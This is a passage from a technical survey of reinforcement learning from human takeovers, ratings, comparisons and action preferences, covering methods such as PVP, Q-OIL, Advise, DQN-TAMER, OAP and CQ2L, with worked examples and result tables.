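4. The learner applies Bellman updates without a reward to all stored steps, including those from step 1: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
5. The agent chooses actions with the highest $Q$.

Each training batch draws half its steps from the person's driving and half from the agent's. Otherwise the agent's steps would far outnumber those from short but important demonstrations, such as pulling away at the start.

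Suppose the agent in the corridor walks from A to C and then tries to go left, but the person takes over and moves it right into the goal. Moving right from C gets a label of +1 and moving left gets −1. If the +1 label holds exactly, the update gives 0.9 to moving right from B and 0.81 to moving right from A, so one takeover gives the agent a reason to go right in every cell. These values reflect how close the agent is to a place where the person has shown it what to do, and are not returns.

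As a result, an action that leads to a takeover can still get a high value. If a car drifts towards a wall and the person steers it away, the rejected action gets −1, but the action before it can get up to 0.9. Peng and colleagues probably reduce this problem by advising people to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which also puts +1 labels on ordinary driving.

Using +1 and −1 as rewards would be simpler, but it fails. A Bellman update needs the state that follows an action, and nobody carried out the rejected action, so the −1 cannot be used. The only reward left is the +1 for the person's steps, which teaches the agent to misbehave so that the person takes over. Peng and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment.

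They ran the main experiments with people at the controls. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, people used a keyboard and the researchers tested the agents on new roads:

| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| PVP without Bellman updates | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
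| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| SAC, with a designed reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| TD3, with a designed reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 70% |

IWR also copies people's actions but gives them extra weight. HACO is an earlier method that learns values from takeovers without fixing the scale of those values. The second row shows how much the unlabelled steps contribute. PVP did even better with a gamepad, reaching 92% with 7,400 human steps. In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP succeeded in 73% of tests, compared with 60% for IWR. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps.

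PVP crashed about 77 times during training, compared with 1,740 times for TD3. But TD3 trained for 25 times as long, so the two crashed at about the same rate per step, and PVP had fewer crashes in total because it learned faster. The comparisons with other takeover methods are also less certain than they appear in the table, since Peng and colleagues repeated these runs fewer times and give no spread for the competing methods.

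PVP assumes that the person can demonstrate the task, always acts well when in control and pays attention throughout. Peng and colleagues list all three as limitations.

### When people step in

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), which introduced IWR, gave an early account of when people take over from a robot in manipulation tasks. It describes people taking over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and handing back control once it is through. This suggests that people respond to a robot that is stuck, whereas in the threshold models they respond to a single bad action.

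Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, in 24 runs totalling about 200,000 steps. The researchers separately trained a reference agent on each task to estimate $Q^*$ and $V^*$, so they could check how good the robot's actions were when people stepped in and when they didn't.

The quality of single actions, measured as the ratio of the robot's $Q^*$ to that of the best action, was nearly the same when people intervened as when they let the robot continue. But progress, the change in $V^*$ over the previous few steps, was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant. A supervisor who responds to low progress would also step in to help the agent that keeps bumping into the wall in A. Each bump has a $Q^*$ only 1.62 below that of the best action, but $V^*$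 stays at 6.2 while the person waits for it to rise.

People's corrections were also worse than the methods above tend to assume. After an average human correction, the reference agent would need 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from success. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher $Q^*$ than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a learner that always ranks the person's action above the robot's will often be wrong.

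Some of this gap may arise because the reference agent learned only one way of doing each task, so its value estimates may be unreliable for a person who grasps the object from the other side. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instructions would explain part of the finding about progress.

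Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor from these data. It takes over with a high probability if

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

and with a lower one otherwise. The best fit was $k = 9$ steps and $\delta = -0.158$. Because this threshold is negative, the fitted model reacts to a clear fall in value, while a mere plateau would not trigger it.

| Model of the supervisor | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
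|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model predicts takeovers better than the other two models, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. It did much better at ranking learning algorithms. Four people trained robots with six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. The progress model gave the same order, and the other two models did not. A random order would match once in 720 tries. Two of the six algorithms, RLIF and HIL, barely learned with real people in the time available, so their relative order means little.

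### Rewarding corrections without rewarding mistakes

If corrections are often poor, the learner shouldn't copy them too faithfully. Teegavarapu and colleagues use them to suggest where the agent should explore. Their method, also called Q-OIL, requires a task reward, such as 1 for success, and adds a small bonus $b$ to every step the person controls.

A bonus like this can create the same kind of loop as praise. Suppose the agent in the corridor wrongly goes back from C to B, and the person then moves it right, which gives it a bonus of 5. Moving right from B is now worth $8 + 5 = 13$. An ordinary Bellman update would raise the value of moving left from C to $-1 + 0.9 \times 13 = 10.7$. This is more than the 10 for entering the goal, so the agent would learn to back away from the goal to get the bonus.

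Q-OIL prevents this by learning two Q-functions, which the researchers call critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the agent's policy, and $b$ is 0 on steps without a takeover. The agent chooses actions by $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both updates take the value of the next state from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus. Moving right from B is still worth 13 in $Q_{\text{opt}}$, and moving left from C is still worth 6.2. In simulation, success stayed stable as the researchers raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus grew.

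The bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the stored steps. Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate the person's corrections, but only weakly.

When four real people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. One person supervised all the runs on a real arm, which had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. In those runs, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives', and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

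The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. They compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Full success, Q-OIL | Full success, BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

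The coffee results come from only ten test runs per method. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest simulated supervisors, and plain imitation was competitive when the simulated supervisors gave perfect corrections.

### Values from before and after the takeover

If value tends to fall before a takeover, the steps leading up to it contain more information than a label of "good enough" or "bad" can record. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns these steps into comparisons. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. Each record contains the robot's path up to the takeover, the path it had planned next and the path the person gave it instead.

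Wang and Fitzgerald tested four hypotheses about what a correction implies. For each one, a neural network learned a value function that agreed with the resulting comparisons. Since nobody can observe people's true values, the researchers judged the networks on two other tasks. One was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, and the other was to forecast how many seconds remained before the takeover. These are the errors from the stage in which the researchers chose the settings:

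| Hypothesis | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path is better on average than the planned one | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the planned one | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before the takeover, each moment is worse than the one before | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises to a peak and then falls until the takeover | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

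The corrected path was more useful for inferring the person's goal, while the steps before the takeover helped more in inferring when it would happen. Wang and Fitzgerald therefore combined the second and third hypotheses, with a separate value function for each. In the final comparison, the combination had the lowest error on goals and the second lowest on timing, but did not differ significantly from the best single hypothesis on either task. On both tasks, it significantly outperformed a version of MILE adapted to learn two value functions. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data, whereas the MILE version inferred their goals less accurately.

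Surprisingly, the steady-decline hypothesis fitted better than the rise-and-fall hypothesis. An agent that walks from A to C and back to B passes through values of 6.2, 8, 10 and 8, so the steady-decline hypothesis is wrong about the first two steps. The rise-and-fall hypothesis may have fitted worse because the learner has to guess where each peak was.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the order of the learned values before forecasting. This increased the error for five of the six models, so the forecasts depended on how values changed over time, which agrees with the Q-OIL study's finding about progress. However, every path in Wang and Fitzgerald's data ended in a takeover, so the results don't show whether value also falls when people decide to leave the robot alone. Training also required the true goal of each task, and the researchers have not yet used the learned values to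 control a robot.

### The cost of watching

Studies of interventions usually report how long the person was in control but not how long they spent watching, which is most of the work. MetaDrive runs at ten steps per second, so PVP's 40,000 steps took about 67 minutes. The person drove for 24 of those minutes with the keyboard, or 12 with the gamepad, and had to watch closely for the rest. The one minute of expert control in Spencer and colleagues' study also excludes the time spent watching. They say that takeovers reduce the burden of staying alert but do not remove it.

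At ten seconds per comparison, a person could answer 400 queries in 67 minutes. The methods that learn directly from comparisons used 100 to 500 human answers on simulated walking and hopping robots. These tasks are too different from driving to compare the results fairly, and the takeover studies did not test their methods against ratings or comparisons. But a person can answer comparisons at any time, take breaks or share the work with others. Live ratings, as in TAMER, require someone to watch, though a lapse in attention usually results only in a missing rating.

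A lapse during supervision can cause an accident, and it also teaches the agent that its mistake was acceptable. Peng and colleagues show that the expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training is at most

$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\kappa$ is the chance per step that the agent does something unwanted and the person misses it, $\epsilon$ is the chance that the person's own action is unwanted, and $\psi$ is the share of steps the person controls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 1\%$, $\epsilon = 2\%$ and $\psi = 30\%$, the limit is 1.6, and missed mistakes account for 1.0 of it. As the agent improves, the person takes over less often and the second term shrinks. The first shrinks only if the agent's mistakes become rarer faster than the person's attention fades.

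An agent is easier to watch when it acts predictably. When Peng and colleagues let PVP choose actions with some randomness in CARLA, the car swerved and the people watching struggled to react in time. The people had to drive almost twice as many steps, and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%.

With a real car, or a robot that works near people, someone may have to watch for safety anyway. Takeovers then require little extra effort, and it would be wasteful not to learn from them. If the agent is in a simulator where crashes are harmless, nobody has to watch, and answering queries is probably a better use of a person's time.

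## Combining human judgements with learning from rewards

Many tasks already have a reward, such as the score in a game or the 10 points for reaching the goal in the corridor. When the reward comes late, a few human judgements can spare the agent much of the search for it. The reward also gives some protection against bad advice, because the agent can find out that a recommended action leads to less reward. This works only if the designer lets what the agent learns from the reward override the judgements.

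Suppose a person says that moving right from B is good. The designer can put this judgement in four places:

| Place | What the judgement does | Does the optimal policy stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent earns a bonus whenever it moves right from B | Only if the bonuses have a particular form |
| Q-values | Moving right from B starts with a higher value | Yes, if later updates can overwrite the value and the agent keeps trying every action |
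| Choice of action | The agent moves right from B more often | The target of value learning does not change, but behaviour does while the influence lasts |
| Penalty for leaving the data | The learner stays near the approved action instead of the recorded one | No, because the penalty affects which policy the agent learns |

### Bonuses and potentials

The simplest option is to add a bonus for approved moves, but this can create the same loops as treating praise as a reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets an extra 5 for every move right, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering the goal from C is worth 15 and shuttling between C and B forever is worth 13.7, so the agent still finishes. With a bonus of 6, entering the goal is worth 16 and shuttling is worth 18.4, so the agent never finishes, even though all the advice was correct. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 2.3 is enough to cause the loop.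 Bahrpeyma recounts a classic case of an agent learning to ride a bicycle, which got extra reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

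to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose a person rates A, B and C at 0, 5 and 10, and the goal has a potential of 0. Moving from B to C earns an extra $0.9 \times 10 - 5 = 4$, and moving back costs $5.5$. From B, shuttling forever adds $(4 - 0.9 \times 5.5)/(1 - 0.81) = -5$ to the return. Walking to the goal adds $4 + 0.9 \times (0 - 10) = -5$ as well.

This is true of every path, because each later potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

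$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every $Q^*$ value in a state therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Even absurd ratings leave the optimal policy unchanged, though they can slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task.

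The potential must be 0 wherever the task ends, or at least not depend on how the agent got there. Otherwise it acts as a bonus or penalty for finishing. If the task never ends, the potential must be bounded.

The best potential is $V^*$. The shaped reward for moving left from C is then $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 - 10 = -3.8$, which is the optimal advantage of that move. The agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next shaped reward, so a person who rates positions well spares it from planning further ahead.

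Most of the methods in this report ask people about actions, and a rating of an action is usually not a difference between two potentials. Bahrpeyma notes that advice about actions is safe only if it influences the choice of action instead of the reward. A designer who wants to use potentials should ask people "How promising is this position?" instead of "Was that a good move?"

The potentials can change as the person gives more answers, provided that the learner subtracts the potential a state had when the agent left it and adds the potential the next state had when the agent arrived. Replaying stored experience makes this harder. If the software updates only the next state's potential in a stored step, the added and subtracted potentials no longer cancel. Updating both is consistent, but the learner's target then changes each time the person's answers change the potentials.

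### A bonus in practice

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used bonuses that are not potential-based. A human operator reviewed recorded play from two Atari games. The software could slow the recordings down, so the method did not need to estimate which action a late key press referred to. The operator marked actions and game positions as good or bad, and could say "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

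A neural network with ten output branches for actions and ten for positions learned to predict these marks. Each branch trained on a different random sample, so disagreement between branches showed where its predictions were uncertain. The agent received a bonus of 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a position that the network predicted was good. It received no bonus where the branches disagreed too much.

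In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points over five runs, compared with about 154 for a human expert and 70.5 for Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. In Skiing, it averaged −4,400, the same as the expert. Before training, the operator gave 500 marks on random play in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, then gave more after every 30 games.

It is less clear how much the game's own reward contributed. Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER, which does not use this reward, scored around 180 in Bowling, so the reward seems to have added little there. In Skiing, FRESH did better than a policy that followed only the predicted marks, which is better evidence for combining human judgements with the reward.

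Xiao and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately in Bowling. Marks on actions alone worked nearly as well as marks on both actions and positions, while marks on positions alone were not enough. With a single branch instead of ten, the average score fell below the expert's and varied more between runs.

The bonuses could have led the agent to loop. An agent that collects 0.3 at every step forever earns a discounted total of 30 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the software clips each game reward to at most 1, as in earlier Atari work. To prevent loops, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next. The penalty worked in both games, but it would also punish an agent with a good reason to wait. As a next step, they suggest turning the network's output into a potential.

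### Judgements as starting values

In a small problem, the designer can get the effect of a fixed potential by using it to set the initial Q-values instead of changing the reward. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora about two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward and starts with all its Q-values at 0, while the other receives only the ordinary reward and starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both change their Q-values by the same amounts, so the values always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. They also behave identically if they choose the highest-valued action, with or without an occasional random move. This equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing one value also changes others.

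Starting values can also reflect judgements of single actions. For example, the designer might set the starting value of moving right from B to 1 and all other starting values to 0. Q-learning with a table reaches the same optimal values whatever the starting values are, if it keeps trying every action and gradually reduces its step size. The agent will try a bad action whose value starts too high and correct the value, but a greedy agent may never try a good action whose value starts too low. It is therefore safer to use praise to raise values than to use criticism to lower them.

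By contrast, PVP keeps its +1 and −1 labels in the training target throughout training, so experience can't overwrite a mistaken label.

### Advise: multiplying two opinions

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) leaves the reward unchanged and lets the person's labels affect only the choice of action. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as a noisy label that is correct with a known probability $C$.

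Suppose an action has received $n_+$ "right" labels and $n_-$ "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of these labels is $C^{n_+}(1-C)^{n_-}$. If it isn't, the probability is $(1-C)^{n_+}C^{n_-}$. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{n_+}(1-C)^{n_-}}{C^{n_+}(1-C)^{n_-} + (1-C)^{n_+}C^{n_-}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $C^{n_-}(1-C)^{n_-}$ leaves only the difference $\Delta = n_+ - n_-$:

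$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For a trainer who is right 80% of the time and has given two more approvals than disapprovals, this is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94$. The value is the same for two approvals and no disapprovals as for twelve approvals and ten disapprovals.

Advise also assumes that only one action per state is optimal, so praise for one action counts against the others. The person's labels then imply a policy of their own:

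$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

The agent learns a second policy, $\pi_R$, from rewards. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent draws many samples from these distributions, and $\pi_R(a \mid s)$ is the share of draws in which action $a$ has the highest value. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

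Suppose experience gives the action a probability of 0.4 against a single alternative with 0.6, and the alternative has no labels. The combined probability is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.94}{0.4 \times 0.94 + 0.6 \times 0.06} \approx 0.91.$$

Each net approval multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so two of them turn the agent's odds of 2:3 into combined odds of 32:3. If more experience later reduces the agent's own probability for this action to 0.02, the combined probability falls to 0.25, because what the agent has learned from reward now outweighs the person's approvals.

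This is harder when the trainer's errors are systematic, which the noisy-label interpretation doesn't account for. If a trainer wrongly believes an action is best and gives it five net approvals, these contribute odds of 1,024:1 in its favour. For the agent to prefer the alternative, its own estimate would have to give that alternative a probability above 99.9%.

### How Advise did with unreliable teachers

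Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three methods that turn each label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the reward. Action biasing adds it to the Q-value, but only when the agent chooses an action. Control sharing sometimes replaces the agent's choice with the action that has the best human score. In the table, 0 means no better than learning without a teacher, and 1 means the highest possible reward over 300 games.

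| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, labels every move | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Right 80% of the time, labels half the moves | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Right 55% of the time, labels every move | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
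| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Other methods sometimes did better than Advise, but Advise never did much worse than learning without a teacher. The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because it was given the true value of $C$ while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. Reward shaping could also trap the agent in loops. In Frogger, this could happen with any reward above 1 per label, and in Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came near.

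The three methods compared with Advise use a time-based schedule to reduce the person's influence, regardless of how many labels the person has given. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states and unchanged settings, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three had almost no effect. The designer would have had to retune their schedules.

In practice nobody knows $C$ exactly. If a designer sets $C$ to 55% for a trainer who is right 80% of the time, two net approvals raise the agent's probability for an action from 0.4 to only 0.5, and in the experiments the labels were nearly useless with this estimate. Setting $C$ to 100% sped up learning in both games, but a single wrong label can then rule out the best action. Griffith and colleagues recommend slightly overestimating $C$. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez,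 2025) extends Advise to several trainers and estimates how reliable each one is.

### DQN-TAMER: advice that fades

Advise counts labels separately for each state, which is impractical when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, use two neural networks instead. One learns Q-values from the environment's reward with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. The other learns to predict the person's ratings, as in Deep TAMER. They meet only when the agent picks an action:

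$$a = \arg\max_a\;\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1. The human weight $\alpha_h$ is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to 37% after 10,000 steps and to 5% after 30,000. The agent therefore mostly follows the person early on, when the Q-values are still uninformative, and follows the reward later. The ratings never enter the Q-network's training target, so bad advice can lead the agent to the wrong states but can't permanently change what the Q-network is trained to learn.

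Arakawa and colleagues tested this in an 8 by 8 maze and in Taxi, a game in which the agent picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. A simulated observer rated a move +1 if it shortened the distance to the current target and −1 otherwise. This distance ignored walls, so the observer could rate a step into a dead end +1. Its ratings arrived up to two steps late, and the learner had a wrong estimate of how often each delay occurred. The observer also skipped some ratings and, in some runs, stopped giving ratings after 30 games.

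DQN-TAMER learned faster than the alternatives and coped best with these problems. Adding the ratings to the reward helped when the ratings were immediate, but was no better than DQN alone when they were delayed. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when ratings were rare, and it stopped improving after the observer left, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the reward.

In a demonstration by Arakawa and colleagues, a small robot car learned to find its way through a maze while a camera filmed a real person's face. Software scored happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned. The researchers did not compare this with the same car learning without a person.

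The fading weight has the same weakness that Griffith and colleagues found in other time-based schedules. In a task that takes a million steps to learn, the person's influence would be gone long before the Q-values became useful. If the weight fades too slowly, the person's mistakes keep affecting behaviour. The designer also has to put the two networks on comparable scales, since a correct delivery in Taxi earns 20 while a rating is at most 1.

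### When the agent may not try anything

In medicine or driving, even a few experimental actions may be too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning avoids them by learning from a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards. The main difficulty is estimating the value of actions that do not appear in the dataset.

Suppose the corridor has a third move in B, a jump, that does not appear in the data. If the network estimates that jumping is worth 20, the Bellman update gives moving right from A a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 17$ instead of the correct 6.2. An agent that could act would discover the error by jumping once, but an offline learner cannot try the jump, so the error remains and spreads to earlier states. Most offline methods therefore penalise actions that differ from the recorded ones, which also prevents the learner from improving much on whoever produced the data.

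A person can help without anyone taking the action. The software shows a recorded state and asks whether the recorded action or the policy's action is better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query*, built OAP on this idea. Its starting point is TD3+BC, an offline method that chooses the policy maximising

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2,$$

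where $a$ is the recorded action and $\lambda$ sets how much the Q-values count. OAP replaces $a$ with $\tilde a$, the preferred action. Suppose the recorded steering angle is 0.2 and the policy chooses 0.6. The penalty is 0.16. If the answer favours the policy, $\tilde a$ becomes 0.6 and the penalty disappears. If the answer favours the recording, the penalty stays.

OAP queries the states where the two actions differ most and spreads the queries throughout training. A network called RankNet learns from the answers, using the same kind of logistic loss as in the section on comparisons, and then predicts answers for the rest of the dataset.

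Yang and colleagues used 100,000 queries on tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. They also trained TD3+BC for 100,000 steps in the environment after offline training.

| Tasks | TD3+BC, data only | With 100,000 practice steps | OAP, with 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 locomotion tasks | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
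| 6 mazes | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| 2 robot hand tasks | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |

Without RankNet's predicted answers, the locomotion average fell from 64.9 to 50.9, which is lower than with no queries at all. Asking about every recorded state raised the average only from 64.9 to 66.7, so RankNet's predictions were nearly as useful as real answers. In the harder maze and robot hand tasks, spreading the queries over training worked much better than saving them until the end.

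### How a correct answer can corrupt Q-values

OAP applies the answer to the policy. Other offline methods make the Q-function conservative instead, and a preferred action can do more harm there. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions the current policy would take and raises the values of recorded actions. The Bellman update limits these changes for recorded actions, because the data contain the reward and the next state.

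Suppose a person correctly says that jumping from B is better than the recorded move, and jumping is actually worth 9. If CQL treats the jump like a recorded action, it raises the jump's value. But the person hasn't said how much better jumping is, and the data contain no jump whose reward could stop the value at 9. If the value rises to 30, moving right from A appears to be worth 26, and the error spreads from there. A neural network may also raise the values of similar actions that are bad.

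Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, call this problem query shift. OAP makes it more likely because it is designed to query the largest differences, and performance dropped substantially when they applied OAP to CQL. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids unfamiliar actions by drawing the alternative action from a model of the recorded behaviour. A learned Q-function is used to judge which action is better, so the method needs no human answers.

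### CQ2L: asking close to the data

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CQ2L, starts by measuring how familiar an action is. Before policy training, a Morse neural network $f_\phi$ learns to reproduce the action it receives if that action is typical of the data in the given state. The familiarity score is

$$M(s,a) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\|f_\phi(s,a) - a\|^2\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A perfect reproduction scores 1. With $\lambda = 1$, an output at a distance of 1 from the action scores 0.61 and one at a distance of 2 scores 0.14. Training raises the scores of recorded actions and lowers those of random ones by minimising

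$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\Big[-\log M(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\text{random}}\,M(s,a')\Big].$$

The second part of the method is a filter for queries. Scores vary a lot between datasets, so the threshold depends on their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\delta = \mu - n\sigma$$

If recorded actions have a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, $n = 2$ gives a threshold of 0.8. The software may ask about a policy action that scores 0.85 but not about one that scores 0.6. A larger $n$ lowers the threshold, which allows queries about lower-scoring actions. Like OAP, CQ2L ranks states by the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, but it then asks only about actions that pass the filter.

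The third part adjusts the penalty inside CQL. For actions $a$ drawn from the current policy, the Q-function minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\text{Bellman error})^2\big].$$

The first term lowers the value of the policy's action and raises that of the preferred action $\tilde a$, which is the recorded action until an answer replaces it. In ordinary CQL the weight $\alpha$ is fixed. In the simplest version of CQ2L it is

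$$\alpha(s,a) = \big(1 - M(s,a)\big)\,\alpha_0,$$

so an action with a score of 0.95 gets 5% of the maximum penalty $\alpha_0$ and one with a score of 0.3 gets 70%. Most scores turned out to be high during training, which made the penalty too weak. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the straight line with a curve that depends on $\mu$, $\sigma$ and an adjustable slope, and that still falls to 0 as the score approaches 1.

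The effect of the filter and the penalty depends on how far an action is from the data. For a familiar action, the penalty is weak and the learner relies on Bellman updates. Near the edge of the data, an answer can extend the range of actions the learner treats as reliable. Far outside the data, the software sends no queries and the penalty pulls the policy back towards recorded behaviour. Because the penalty changes, old answers also don't hold back a policy that has since found better actions. CQ2L has no counterpart to RankNet and uses only the answers it receives.

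### Results and what they owe to the answers

Zhou and colleagues tested CQ2L on nine locomotion tasks and six mazes from D4RL, with five runs of each. In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal and gets no reward on the way.

| Method | Information beyond the dataset | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | None | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| CPI | None | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| OAP | 100,000 answers | 82.3 | 48.6 |
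| CQL with online fine-tuning | 250,000 environment steps | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| SPOT with online fine-tuning | 250,000 environment steps | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| CQ2L | 90,000 answers | 91.4 | 75.8 |

On average, CQ2L did better than CQL fine-tuned with 250,000 steps of practice. In the mazes, it did about as well as SPOT, the best of the five fine-tuned methods, which was ahead in the medium mazes but behind in the large ones. This suggests that accurate answers can replace practice where practice is too dangerous.

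CQ2L's lead over OAP is harder to interpret. OAP had no public code, so Zhou and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper, which used an older version of the maze datasets and a different base method, TD3+BC. OAP gained 9.5 points over TD3+BC on the nine locomotion tasks and 24.0 in the mazes in that paper, while CQ2L gained 12.3 and 26.8 over CQL. Much of CQ2L's lead in the mazes therefore comes from starting with a stronger method. OAP's failure when combined with CQL is better evidence that the filter and the adaptive penalty matter.

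CPI uses no human judgements, yet it scores within 1.5 points of CQ2L in locomotion and beats it in three of the six mazes, by 26 points in one of them. Human judgements seem to help most in the two large mazes, where CQ2L scored 65.4 and 73.2, compared with 20.6 and 45.2 for CPI.

The ablation, which tested the query filter and the adaptive penalty separately on four tasks, fits this pattern. In the two locomotion tasks, the adaptive penalty helped and the filter made little difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to frequent rewards and data that already cover most situations. In the two mazes, the filter mattered more. They suggest that preferred actions near the data can connect parts of different recorded routes, letting the robot complete a route that no single recording contains.

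### If people had to answer

No person answered any of these queries. In CQ2L, the answers came from the Q-function of a stronger policy, which always chose the action with the higher value. Zhou and colleagues trained that policy with a method that learns from data first and then practises in the environment. The learner could avoid practising there only because another agent had already done so. OAP's answers also came from a trained expert. Yang and colleagues have in mind companies that let others query such a model without sharing it, in which case 90,000 answers may be easy to obtain.

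At ten seconds each, a person would need 250 hours to give that many judgements. They also could not answer many of the questions. One action of the maze robot is a set of eight motor commands for a brief step, and nobody can tell from two such sets which will bring the robot closer to the goal. The method is more plausible for decisions that experts already make one at a time, such as choosing a dose, but neither study tested this.

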